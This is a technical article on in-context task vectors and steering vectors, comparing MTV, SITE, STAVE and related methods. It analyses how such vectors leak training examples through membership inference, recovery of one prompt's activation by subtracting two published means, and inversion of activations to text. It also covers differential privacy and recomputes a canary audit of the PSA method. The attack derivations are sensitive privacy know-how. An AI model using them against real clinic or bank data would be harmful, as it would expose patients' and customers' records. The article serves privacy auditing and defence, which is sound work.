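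$$z_{\ell h} \leftarrow (1 - \alpha_{\ell h})\, z_{\ell h} + \alpha_{\ell h}\, \mu_{\ell h}.$$

Because the weights are continuous, gradient descent can adjust them without sampling masks. Park and colleagues ran 400 steps per task on Llama 3.1 8B, using 57 tasks from the work on function vectors and three harder benchmarks. The last column averages the four groups.

| | Function-vector tasks | ANLI | MMLU-Pro | Big-Bench Hard | Average |
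|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No demonstrations | 9.9 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 | 11.1 |
| 10 in prompt | 76.8 | 44.0 | 36.5 | 47.2 | 51.1 |
| MTV | 73.2 | 34.7 | 34.1 | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| SITE, one prompt | 89.7 | 46.4 | 37.2 | 56.8 | 57.5 |
| SITE, 50 prompts | 90.0 | 47.3 | 38.8 | 58.0 | 58.5 |
| LoRA | 86.8 | 45.8 | 41.0 | 60.4 | 58.5 |

SITE beats MTV by 12.4 points using the same kind of values, which suggests that MTV's head search is its main weakness on text. Averaging contributes little, since activations from a single prompt with ten examples do nearly as well as an average over 50 such prompts, much as a single pass did for VILA. The other 49 prompts add no more than a point, which is less than one would expect if averaging captured information from hundreds of examples.

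Most weights ended up close to 0 or 1, with about half the heads on each side. When Park and colleagues inserted recorded activations only into the heads with high weights, average accuracy was 57.3%. When they used the other half instead, it was 6.2%, lower than with no vector.

The choice of heads can itself encode part of the task. When the model had to find the only adjective among five words, accuracy was 94.3% with the task's activations placed in the heads chosen for that task, but 3.3% with the same activations in heads chosen for finding a verb among adjectives. Similar tasks can share heads, however. Translation into German scored 68.2% with the heads chosen for German and 71.4% with those chosen for French.

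SITE needs labels to train its weights, though Park and colleagues found that 30 to 50 labelled examples are usually enough. Lengthening the prompt to 100 demonstrations let the model match SITE on news classification and on finding the names of organisations.

### Trained vectors for images

Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, train both vectors of their method, STAVE, and add them before the first layer. The readout vector goes to the final token and the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:". The context vector goes to the image, the question and the rest of the prompt. Together they contain 8,192 numbers in most of the models. STAVE does better than four demonstrations on newer vision-language models too:

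| Model and dataset | No demonstrations | 4 in prompt | STAVE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VizWiz | 48.1 | 54.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, OK-VQA | 54.5 | 43.0 | 64.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, VizWiz | 27.7 | 56.5 | 68.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, OK-VQA | 19.4 | 47.4 | 58.9 |

In a separate test with 1,000 training examples, the method also beat prompts with 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations on LLaVA and Idefics2. It barely needs demonstrations during training, because it learns almost entirely from the answers to the training questions. Each question normally appears once with demonstrations and once without. When Ding and colleagues left out the version with demonstrations, accuracy on VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, dropped by only 0.1 points.

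Other trained methods perform almost as well. *HIFICL* (2026) trains artificial tokens inside every attention head and reports 74.7% for LLaVA on VQAv2. Ding and colleagues measured 75.4% for HIFICL and 76.1% for STAVE, which has 272 times fewer trained parameters. They also found that a method trained only without demonstrations can fail when given one. Adding one demonstration to the prompt lowered HIFICL's score for LLaVA's image captions from 138.0 to 3.4.

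Ding and colleagues also reran MTV and STV, which both averaged below STAVE on Idefics2 and Qwen-VL. They conclude that fitting the values to the answers matters more than choosing where to put them, but their results on text don't support this. On the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues, averaged over five language models, STAVE scores 91.5% and SITE 91.0%, compared with 90.8% for fifteen demonstrations in the prompt and 75.8% for the original task vector. SITE learns only where to put recorded activations, so for short answers in text, well-placed recorded activations contain almost everything useful that a trained vector does.

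Images may be different, since clustering raised STV's score on VizWiz by 9.1 points and *MAST* (2026) finds that activations for visual tasks form several groups whose directions conflict. A single mean therefore works badly for a mixture of tasks. Testing SITE's weights and STV's clusters on the same image tasks would show how much of MTV's shortfall on images comes from averaging, but nobody has done this yet.

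### Dependence on single examples

Research on these methods measures accuracy and efficiency, but not how much a vector reveals about its examples. Park and colleagues suggest that sharing vectors instead of raw examples can improve privacy, but they don't test this. The effects described here are therefore inferences from how each method computes a vector's values.

Suppose replacing the contents of one pass out of 100 moves one head's activation in that pass by a distance of 1. MTV's average for that head then moves by 0.01. STV divides the activations into 16 clusters of about six each, so the centre of the affected cluster moves by about 0.16. With 32 clusters, where Ma and colleagues found that accuracy levels off, it moves by about 0.32. K-means doesn't keep clusters the same size, so an unusual pass may end up alone in a cluster whose centre is an exact copy of its activation.

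Replacing the pass can also change which centre the search selects, or which heads rank in the top 64. In that case the inserted value jumps from one centre to another. More passes make such a jump less likely but not smaller, so the worst-case influence of one example is much harder to bound than for a mean.

The labelled examples in STV's search can leave less information in the result, because they decide only which of 16 candidates goes into each of 64 heads, which is at most 256 bits. This limit doesn't guarantee privacy, since a single bit can be enough to show whether someone's example was present.

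*MAST* could reveal individual examples more directly because it builds on medoids. A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the others, so it is an actual data point rather than a combination of several.

Methods that make a new vector for each query have a different problem. Kwon and colleagues fit their method with 256 unlabelled queries, but every query follows the same 30 demonstrations, so adding queries cannot dilute any one demonstration. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (2026) describes Adaptive Task Vectors, a method that trains a small language model to generate the vector, and that model could itself memorise examples.

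An example's influence on a trained vector is no longer simply divided by the number of examples, because each update starts from the current vector. Changing an example therefore alters its own update and every later one. In the antonym experiment, training could draw each example about four times. An unusual example tends to have a high loss and a large gradient, so it may pull the vector further than an ordinary one. Training also raises the probability of correct answers to the training questions in particular, which many membership inference attacks are designed to detect.

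On the other hand, a few thousand numbers that must serve every query leave little room for memorising examples. A small difference between the average loss on training examples and on new ones would make such attacks harder, and Ding and colleagues prove an upper limit on this difference. But for 8,192 numbers and 1,000 examples, the limit is more than twice the largest possible loss, so it doesn't restrict the difference at all.

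SITE loses only one point of accuracy when it uses one prompt instead of 50, but all the inserted values then come from ten examples and one query. Averaging may therefore be worth keeping for privacy even where it hardly improves accuracy.

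## What an average can reveal about one example

When MTV averages activations over 100 prompts, each prompt contributes one hundredth of the result. The average can still reveal information about the people whose photographs and questions are in the prompts. Anyone who has the average and knows the other 99 activations can calculate the last one exactly, and an attacker who knows none of the individual activations may still be able to tell whether a particular person's record was in the data.

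### Who could learn what

Suppose a skin clinic makes a task vector from 400 photographs, each with a question and a diagnosis. The vector might reveal that a certain patient's photograph was among the 400. It might also reveal what is in a record, such as the diagnosis, or a fact about the patients as a group, such as that most of them have eczema.

Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in the data. The attacker usually has the record already, but Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, point out that membership itself can be sensitive. The original attacks, beginning in 2008, concerned medical studies that compared people with a rare condition to a control group, so placing someone in the patient group revealed that they had the condition. Membership is also the simplest thing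 to detect, and a successful attack is a warning that worse leaks may be possible.

To be useful, the vector has to convey some facts about the group, such as which diagnoses the clinic uses and how it words them. An observer could also learn from the other 399 records that most patients have eczema, whether or not a given patient took part. Privacy methods for averages therefore protect individual records and leave group facts visible.

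An attacker's options depend on what they can see. A customer of the clinic's service sees only the model's answers. Ngong and colleagues, who add noise to MTV's averages, assume an attacker like this, who can ask any number of questions but cannot look inside the model. A partner who downloads the vector, or an intruder who copies it, has the actual numbers. An insider has the vector and also knows the other examples, perhaps from collecting them. *PSA* (Goel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital or bank that steers a model with its customers' records, and an attacker who extracts information from the steering vector or checks whether a certain patient's data went into it.

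Customers can learn more if the service returns probabilities as well as words. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) reconstructs hidden prompts from the model's probabilities for each next token, and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) recovers texts of up to 17 tokens from the scores behind those probabilities, and reconstructs four times as many texts exactly as the best earlier method. Both attacks target text in the model's prompt, but a task vector keeps the clinic's examples out of the prompt. The model therefore has no text to copy, and a customer has to infer the examples' influence from the answers.

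### Finding one activation by subtraction

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the activations from $n$ prompts and $\mu_n$ their mean. An insider who knows all but the last can calculate it:

$$a_n = n\mu_n - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} a_i.$$

Since MTV runs on open models, they don't need a record of the other activations and can compute them by running the other prompts through the same model.

An attacker who has two versions of the vector doesn't need to know any of the examples. If the clinic adds one prompt and publishes a new mean, then

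$$a_{n+1} = (n+1)\mu_{n+1} - n\mu_n.$$

Suppose one number in the vector goes from 0.40 to 0.42 when the clinic adds its 101st prompt. The new prompt's value is 101 × 0.42 − 100 × 0.40 = 2.42. In a common 16-bit format, rounding may shift each stored mean by about 0.0001, which can put the calculated value off by up to 0.025. If the clinic adds ten prompts between versions, the same calculation gives only the mean of those ten.

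The attacker now has an activation and may be able to recover the photograph or diagnosis behind it by guessing. For example, if an insider knows everything in the new prompt except the diagnosis, and there are 50 possible diagnoses, they can run the model on all 50 versions and see which one reproduces the activation.

### Testing for membership

An attacker who doesn't know the other records can still test for membership, because every record pulls the mean slightly towards itself. Let $z$ be the activation for the record in question, $\bar x$ the published mean, and $\mu$ the average over everyone who might have been in the data. The attacker calculates

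$$\text{score} = (\bar x - \mu) \cdot (z - \mu).$$

For someone outside the data, positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so the score is near zero. A member's score is higher by about $\|z - \mu\|^2 / n$. The effect on any single number is too small to notice, but it adds up over thousands of numbers. With $d$ independent numbers, each scaled to have a variance of one, a typical member's score is $d/n$ higher, while the standard deviation due to chance is only $\sqrt{d/n}$.

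Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, worked out how well the best possible attacker of this kind can do. They give each record a leakage score

$$m = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{(z_j - \mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the $j$th number. When membership and non-membership are equally likely beforehand, the attacker is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{m}/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

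| Leakage score $m$ | Best attacker's accuracy |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 56% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 84% |
| 10 | 94% |

A typical record has a score of $d/n$. Azize and Basu checked their theory in simulations with 1,000 records of 5,000 numbers each, where the typical score was 5 and the accuracy was 87%. MTV's 131,072 numbers and 100 prompts would give a score of about 1,311, which would make detection practically certain.

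The real figure is probably much lower. Azize and Basu assume that the numbers vary independently, but the activations of one model on one task tend to be correlated. The attacker would have to estimate these correlations from other records, and is unlikely to have enough of them. The activation $z$ also depends on the rest of its prompt, so an attacker who has only one photograph must approximate it. If the approximation is at an angle $\theta$ to the true activation, after adjusting for the variances, the leakage score is multiplied by $\cos^2\theta$, which is a quarter at 60 degrees. If only 100 of the dimensions were usable, a typical score would be 1 and the accuracy would be at most 69%.

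A slightly inaccurate mean can still reveal whose records went into it. Gaucher and colleagues analyse the mean of $n$ records, each with $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, where $d$ is larger than $n$. Their attack works against every procedure whose error per number is much smaller than $\sqrt{d}/n$ standard deviations, however the procedure introduces that error. With high probability, the attack identifies at least one member, and it misidentifies any given outsider as a member with probability at most $1/(2n)$. For 131,072 numbers and 100 prompts, $\sqrt{d}/n$ is 3.6, so under these assumptions even a very inaccurate mean would expose at least one prompt.

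Tests on real data can also make an attack look better than it is. *Genesis Steering* (2026) cautions that members and non-members may differ in ways other than membership. If all the members' photographs came from one clinic's camera and the non-members' did not, an attack might only be detecting the camera.

### Recovering text from an activation

An activation looks like a meaningless list of numbers, but it can contain enough information to reconstruct the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost never produce the same activation at the last token. If $r(s)$ is the final activation for prompt $s$, then with probability one over the model's random starting weights,

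$$s \neq s' \;\Longrightarrow\; r(s) \neq r(s').$$

The proof treats the difference between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. Random weights have no chance of being in that set, and ordinary training does not move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same activation.

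Their algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the text one token at a time. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that activation. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. However, SIPIT needs the activations at every position, and a task vector usually contains only those at the last. The last activation is enough in principle to recover the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

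Later work qualifies this result. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no two prompts with identical activations at full precision or at eight bits per number, but found a few at four bits. The most similar prompts also became harder to tell apart as prompts got longer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, and uses "invertible" only where someone can find the inversion in practice.

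In practice, attackers who have the activations at every position can often recover the text. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With a longer search and more candidate tokens, they recovered 97.5%. Most errors were in common words such as "the", while words with more content were recovered almost perfectly, so names and diagnoses would be among the easiest things to recover. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025), attacks on medical dialogues still recovered text with a similar meaning after the researchers added enough noise to seriously damage the model's answers.

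The experiments closest to a task vector use only the last token's activation. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to convert this activation into input for a second language model, which then writes out the text. This method recovered about half the tokens in 16-token passages from Wikipedia. In tests with longer passages, it reproduced the start of a biography of the actor Phil LaMarr almost word for word, but it turned a passage about films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards into one about the 80th. For Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap with the original words fell from about 60% at 8 tokens to 36% at 64. For a smaller Llama model, it was 30% at 128 and 256 tokens, though the output often kept the topic.

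Zhao and colleagues also tried summaries of medical cases. The method kept some of the clinical information but invented details, including an implausible body mass index. Such inventions are a common problem, which *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce. An attacker could learn roughly what was wrong with a patient but be misled about the details.

MTV's prompts are much longer than any of these, with 1,280 tokens of images alone in Qwen-VL, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision models as an open problem. But MTV records the output of every head in every layer. In a text model, those outputs for one prompt, together with its last token, are enough to calculate that token's activation at every layer. One prompt's recording therefore contains at least as much information as the single activations that Zhao and colleagues decoded.

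### Why a mean is harder to decode

These methods all start from the activations of one prompt. In a mean over 100 prompts, the other 99 contribute 99% of the total. SIPIT can tolerate an error of up to half the distance between the two closest candidate activations. If an attacker treats the mean as an approximation of one prompt's activation, the error is about as large as the distance between unrelated prompts, far more than SIPIT can tolerate. Adding tokens one at a time doesn't work either, because no single prompt produced the mean.

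The size of the vector does not rule out recovering text from it. Suppose the bank from the earlier example averages 400 messages of 50 tokens each. At 17 bits per token, enough for a vocabulary of about 130,000, the messages contain at most 340,000 bits. The vector has 131,072 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 2.1 million bits. But an attacker would have to find all the messages together, and there are far too many possible collections to check them all. The proof that different prompts have different activations does not cover averages.

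Decoding a mean is more likely to reveal what the prompts have in common than the details of any one of them, as when Hendel and colleagues' translation vector produced the words "English" and "translate". An insider who has isolated one activation by subtraction avoids this difficulty, because they can decode that activation directly.

### When one record counts for more

Some task vectors, such as Hendel and colleagues' original ones and those from the one-prompt version of SITE, come from a single prompt. With $n = 1$, the stored values are that prompt's activations, so the attacks on single activations apply without any subtraction.

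In an ordinary average, unusual records are the most exposed. The leakage score grows with the square of a record's distance from the average, so a record three times as far away as a typical one has nine times the score. If the best attacker is right 69% of the time about the typical record, they are right 93% of the time about the more distant one. A patient with a rare disease may have such a record, so their risk can be high even when the average risk is low.

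The effects of several records from one person also add up. If a patient appears in five of the clinic's prompts and all five move the mean in the same direction, they move it five times as far as one would, and the leakage score is 25 times as high. An accuracy of 56% would then rise to 79%.

The same thing happens when one example appears in several passes. MTV selects demonstrations at random for each pass, so it reuses examples when the collection is small. If 100 passes use four demonstrations each, drawn from 50 photographs, each photograph appears eight times on average, and one could appear far more often by chance. Ngong and colleagues prevent this by putting each example in exactly one prompt.

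One demonstration can also influence more than a quarter of a pass's activation. An attention head can put nearly all its weight on that demonstration, or respond differently to the others because of it. Without further restrictions, the worst case is that changing one demonstration changes the pass's entire activation.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a guarantee that covers all these cases. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one record. A procedure $M$ that uses some randomness is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $O$ of possible results,

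$$P(M(D) \in O) \le e^{\varepsilon} P(M(D') \in O) + \delta.$$

For the clinic, $M$ is the procedure that makes the vector, and $D'$ is the dataset with one patient's record replaced by another. Any vector the clinic might publish must be nearly as likely with $D'$ as with the original dataset. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the two probabilities can differ. The factor $e^\varepsilon$ is 1.11 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2.72 at $\varepsilon = 1$.

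The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. It should be well below $1/n$, because a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability $1/n$ satisfies the definition with $\delta = 1/n$ but still exposes one person on average.

An ordinary mean is not differentially private for any useful $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, because it involves no randomness. A vector that one dataset produces with probability 1 has probability 0 under a neighbouring dataset with a different mean. Azize and Basu find some inherent privacy in an ordinary mean, but only because their attacker doesn't know the other records. Differential privacy also protects against insiders who know those records, because it compares datasets in which they are all the same.

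A bound on probabilities is hard to interpret, so it helps to translate $\varepsilon$ into an attacker's accuracy. Suppose an attacker knows every record but one and has narrowed that one down to two equally likely possibilities. If $\delta$ is negligible, they can guess right with probability at most

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}}.$$

| $\varepsilon$ | Highest possible accuracy |
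|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (Joo, Koh and Jung, 2025) describes $\varepsilon$ values of 1, 3 and 8 as strong, moderate and weak protection. According to the table, even moderate protection ($\varepsilon = 3$) allows an attacker an accuracy of up to 95%. The accuracies in the table are upper limits, and real attackers usually know less and do worse.

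An attacker's final odds also depend on the starting odds, which the vector can multiply by at most $e^\varepsilon$ when $\delta$ is negligible. If an attacker initially thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a patient is in the data, then at $\varepsilon = 1$ the vector can raise this to at most about 2.7 in a thousand.

The guarantee covers a single record, so it is weaker for a patient who has several. For a patient with five records, an $\varepsilon$ of 1 becomes 5, and the highest possible accuracy rises from 73% to 99%. To protect patients, a clinic has to define neighbouring datasets as those that differ in all of one patient's records.

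### Clipping and noise

To make a mean private, one first needs to know how much a single record can change it. This is its sensitivity,

$$\Delta = \max_{D, D'} \|f(D) - f(D')\|_2,$$

where $f$ is the calculation without noise and the maximum is over all neighbouring datasets. Activations have no convenient maximum length, so researchers impose one by clipping. They leave an activation alone if its length is at most $C$, and otherwise shrink it to that length:

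$$\tilde a_i = a_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|a_i\|_2}\right).$$

If each record appears in only one of $n$ prompts, replacing a record can at most reverse an activation of length $C$, which moves the mean by $2C/n$. If neighbouring datasets instead differ by removing a record, with its activation set to zero and $n$ unchanged, the mean moves by at most $C/n$. Interpreting a guarantee therefore requires knowing how it defines neighbours. Goel and colleagues use the larger limit, which becomes $2/n$ at each layer because they divide the clipped vectors by $C$.

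The Gaussian mechanism then adds independent, normally distributed noise to every number in the mean, with standard deviation

$$\sigma = \frac{\Delta \sqrt{2 \ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

The standard proof of this formula covers values of $\varepsilon$ up to 1. Ngong and colleagues use a more exact calculation, the analytic Gaussian mechanism, which also works for larger values.

With $C = 10$, $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the sensitivity is 0.2 and $\sigma$ is about 0.97. Adding this noise to two versions of the vector makes subtraction useless, because multiplying the means by 101 and 100 also multiplies the noise. The result has noise with a standard deviation of about 137 per number, while the activation the attacker is looking for has a length of at most 10.

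The noise also makes the vector less useful. Its total length over all 131,072 numbers is about 350, which is 35 times the greatest possible length of the mean. Raising $C$ doesn't help, because the noise grows with it. With 10,000 prompts, the ratio of noise to the mean's greatest possible length would fall to 0.35. Without that many prompts, the clinic has to publish fewer numbers, accept a larger $\varepsilon$, or hope that the model still works with noise much larger than the signal.

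Smaller amounts of noise still help against attackers who don't know the other records. Azize and Basu show that adding noise with variance equal to the mean's sampling variance halves the leakage score. For a record with an initial score of 4, this lowers the best attacker's accuracy from 84% to 76%.

### Repeated releases and unlimited queries

Privacy losses add up when a clinic publishes several results from the same records. By the composition theorem, publishing an $(\varepsilon_1, \delta_1)$-private result and an $(\varepsilon_2, \delta_2)$-private result gives a total guarantee of $(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2, \delta_1 + \delta_2)$. Two versions of a vector, each at $\varepsilon = 1$, therefore have a combined $\varepsilon$ of 2. Losses also add up within a single vector. Goel and colleagues add noise separately at each layer, so a vector with $\varepsilon = 1$ at each of five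 layers has a total $\varepsilon$ of 5. More precise accounting can give a smaller total, but repeated releases still weaken the guarantee.

Under the post-processing rule, a calculation on a private result can't weaken the result's privacy guarantee unless the calculation uses the private records again. Once the clinic has added noise to the vector, it can therefore use the vector to answer any number of questions without further privacy loss. The method that Joo and colleagues propose lacks this advantage because it consults the private examples again for every question, so the privacy losses accumulate.

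Post-processing also means that the guarantee holds against a partner who has the full vector as well as a customer who sees only answers. But it does not cover the head mask if the clinic chooses the heads using the private labelled examples. That choice needs its own privacy guarantee, whose $\varepsilon$ counts towards the total.

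## Measuring leakage with planted examples

A differential privacy guarantee limits what any attacker can learn. To find out how much a real attacker learns, researchers can plant an invented example, called a canary, in the data and test whether they can detect it afterwards. Goel and colleagues did this for steering vectors when they introduced PSA (Private Steering for LLM Alignment), a method that adds noise to a vector to protect the examples used to make it. Their published error rates imply more leakage than the $\varepsilon$ values printed beside them, and more than the added noise should allow.

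### How PSA adds noise

PSA is a private version of Contrastive Activation Addition, so each record is a prompt $p_i$ with two contrasting completions, $c_i^+$ and $c_i^-$. At each chosen layer, the method has three steps:

1. Subtract the two last-token activations, $d_i = h(p_i, c_i^+) - h(p_i, c_i^-)$.
2. Clip the difference to a length of $C$ and divide it by $C$, so that no record contributes a vector longer than 1:
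$$\bar d_i = \frac{d_i}{\max(C, \|d_i\|_2)}.$$
3. Average the results and add independent, normally distributed noise to every number:
$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar d_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The model then adds $v$ to its activations at every token, in layers 11 to 15 for the models with seven billion parameters. If the threshold $C$ were computed from the private records, for example as the length of the longest difference, it could reveal something about them, so Goel and colleagues suggest estimating it from a small public dataset.

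They fixed the noise at $\sigma = 0.02$ and $\delta$ at $1/(5n)$, then worked out $\varepsilon$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and a sensitivity of $2/n$, the formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\sqrt{2 \ln 6{,}250}}{1{,}000 \times 0.02} \approx 0.42$$

per layer, or 2.1 over five layers, which agrees with the 0.4 and 2.0 they print apart from rounding. The five values of $\delta$ also add up, to $1/n$, which is large enough to allow the exposure of one person on average.

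Gaussian noise does not fail in that way, and PSA's actual protection should be stronger than its stated guarantee. One record can move all five vectors together by at most $\sqrt{5} \times 2/1{,}000 = 0.0045$. Treating the five as a single release with this sensitivity gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.5 for the same total $\delta$.

Because the noise is the same for every dataset, small datasets get weaker protection. With 290 records, $\varepsilon$ is 1.3 per layer and 6.6 in total. The per-layer value is already beyond the range of the standard proof.

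### What the noise costs

Goel and colleagues tested PSA on multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as hallucination (giving false information) and corrigibility (accepting human correction). The table shows how often, in percent, Llama-2 7B Chat chose the answer that matches the behaviour. Both steered versions use $C = 10$.

| Behaviour | Records | Total $\varepsilon$ | No steering | Clipped, no noise | PSA |
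|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sycophancy | 1,000 | 2.0 | 65.3 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| Hallucination | 1,000 | 2.0 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Refusal | 408 | 4.7 | 69.7 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| Survival instinct | 903 | 2.3 | 45.0 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Short-term reward | 950 | 2.1 | 79.7 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 360 | 5.4 | 22.8 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Corrigibility | 290 | 6.6 | 79.7 | 91.4 | 91.5 |

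The noise lowers accuracy by at most 1.7 points. But for the four behaviours with an $\varepsilon$ near 2, PSA gains only 0.8 to 3.5 points over the unsteered model, so the noise had little gain to remove. The two behaviours with large gains have the weakest privacy guarantees. In a separate test, Goel and colleagues tripled the noise, which would lower $\varepsilon$ for corrigibility to about 2.2. Accuracy was then 85.4%, still 5.7 points above the unsteered model.

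The column without noise still includes clipping and rescaling, so it differs from ordinary, unprotected steering. Goel and colleagues compare PSA with unprotected steering in a chart covering four models. They report that on Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen, PSA comes close to unprotected steering and always beats no steering. It sometimes beats unprotected steering too, as on refusal and corrigibility. They give exact accuracies for both methods only for vectors with their signs reversed, which are meant to suppress the behaviours. On Llama-2, unprotected steering suppressed five of the seven behaviours more strongly than PSA did. For example, it lowered corrigibility from 79.7% to 67.0%, while PSA lowered it to 70.1%. On Qwen, the two methods never differed by more than 1.5 points.

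PSA had less effect on free text. GPT-4 rated Llama-2's answers out of ten for how strongly they showed each behaviour. For sycophancy, the scores were 1.45 without steering, 1.57 with unprotected steering and 1.47 with PSA. On four of the seven behaviours, the PSA score was within 0.04 of the score without steering. The accuracy results may not hold in other settings either. *PrivSV* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues) reports 47.7% for PSA on refusal with Mistral at $\varepsilon = 2$, compared with 83.8% for unprotected steering.

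The noise does surprisingly little harm, given that it is longer than the vector it hides. A layer of Llama-2 7B has 4,096 numbers, so noise of 0.02 per number has a total length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{4{,}096} = 1.28$, while the clipped mean cannot be longer than 1. Adding the noise therefore turns the vector by at least about 52 degrees, although Goel and colleagues suggest that its direction barely changes. A more likely explanation is that the model tolerates small pushes in random directions. Larger pushes can still disrupt its answers. With noise of 0.06 and a sycophancy vector, Llama-2 responded to a question about the capital of France with more questions about France.

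### Planting a canary

The attack uses nonsense words of six or seven letters that all start with the same letter. The model cannot know anything about them from its training. For each trial, Goel and colleagues pick an anchor and two targets. Their example asks where "Velora" is located, with the anchor "Vessel" in front of the question and the invented places "Vastraa" and "Vellith" as the possible answers. The attack then goes as follows:

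1. Flip a coin to decide whether the planted record pairs the anchor with the first target or the second.
2. Add that one record to the ordinary ones for hallucination, make the steering vector, and steer the model with it.
3. Put the anchor in a prompt and sample 100 answers at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that lets the answers vary.
4. Count the answers that contain the first target. If there are more than 40 for Llama-2, or more than 70 for Qwen-2.5, conclude that the first target was in the data.

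The attacker needs only the model's text output, not its probabilities. Because of the coin flip, the two cases are alike except for the planted word. A canary is an unusual record, so this test is closer to a worst case than a test with typical records would be.

### Recomputing the empirical $\varepsilon$

A false positive is a trial in which the attacker wrongly concludes that the first target was in the data. A false negative is one in which they miss it. Differential privacy restricts how low both rates can be. If the guarantee holds, then

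$$1 - \text{FNR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \text{FPR} + \delta,$$

and the same holds with the two rates exchanged. Solving both inequalities for $\varepsilon$ gives the formula that Goel and colleagues use for the empirical $\varepsilon$:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{emp}} = \max\left( \ln \frac{1 - \delta - \text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\; \ln \frac{1 - \delta - \text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}} \right).$$

This is the smallest $\varepsilon$ consistent with the attacker's success. The table gives the rates reported over 1,000 trials, with the printed $\varepsilon$ next to the value from the formula. The accuracies assume the coin came up heads half the time.

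| | False positives | False negatives | Attacker's accuracy | Printed $\varepsilon$ | Recomputed $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2, unprotected | 4% | 1.8% | 97.1% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama-2, PSA | 10% | 19% | 85.5% | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-2.5, unprotected | 2% | 0.5% | 98.8% | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, PSA | 9% | 50% | 70.5% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The largest discrepancy is for protected Llama-2, where the second logarithm is $\ln(0.81/0.10) \approx 2.1$. The first logarithm alone gives 1.6 for protected Llama-2 and 0.6 for protected Qwen. The published table has these two numbers in reverse order, so it probably swaps the models and leaves out the second logarithm. When Yang and colleagues reran the attack for *PrivSV*, they repeated PSA's figures for Qwen unchanged, so those figures are not an independent check.

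The correction matters because Goel and colleagues conclude from the printed values that the guarantee is conservative and that privacy is better in practice. For Llama-2, the corrected empirical value is about the same as the stated guarantee. Even if the value of 0.6 had been correct, it would not have supported their conclusion, because an attack can only establish a minimum for leakage, and a better attack might detect more.

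They also give no confidence intervals. With about 500 trials for each outcome of the coin flip, the true false positive rate for protected Llama-2 could plausibly be between 7% and 13%, and the false negative rate between 16% and 22%. The empirical $\varepsilon$ could then be between about 1.8 and 2.4. That range excludes 0.6 but is too wide to show whether the attack exceeds the stated limit of 2.0. The 0.5% false negative rate for unprotected Qwen corresponds to only two or three missed canaries, so its empirical $\varepsilon$ of 5.3 is even less certain.

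### Why the attack works too well

Even an attacker with the vectors themselves should not have reached 85%. The planted record can move the five vectors by at most 0.0045 in total, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 per number. If every trial uses new noise, the best possible attacker is right with probability

$$\Phi\left( \frac{0.0045}{2 \times 0.02} \right) \approx 54\%.$$

This limit applies to any attack on PSA with 1,000 records. The reported accuracies of 85.5% and 70.5% are too far above it to be due to chance.

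One possible explanation is that Goel and colleagues drew the noise once and reused it. They do not say whether they redrew it. The guarantee is about probabilities over fresh noise, so repeated trials with the same noise do not test it, and an attacker who sets a threshold for that noise could do much better than 54%. Another possibility is that the code for the attack differed from the published method, for example in how it clipped the canary.

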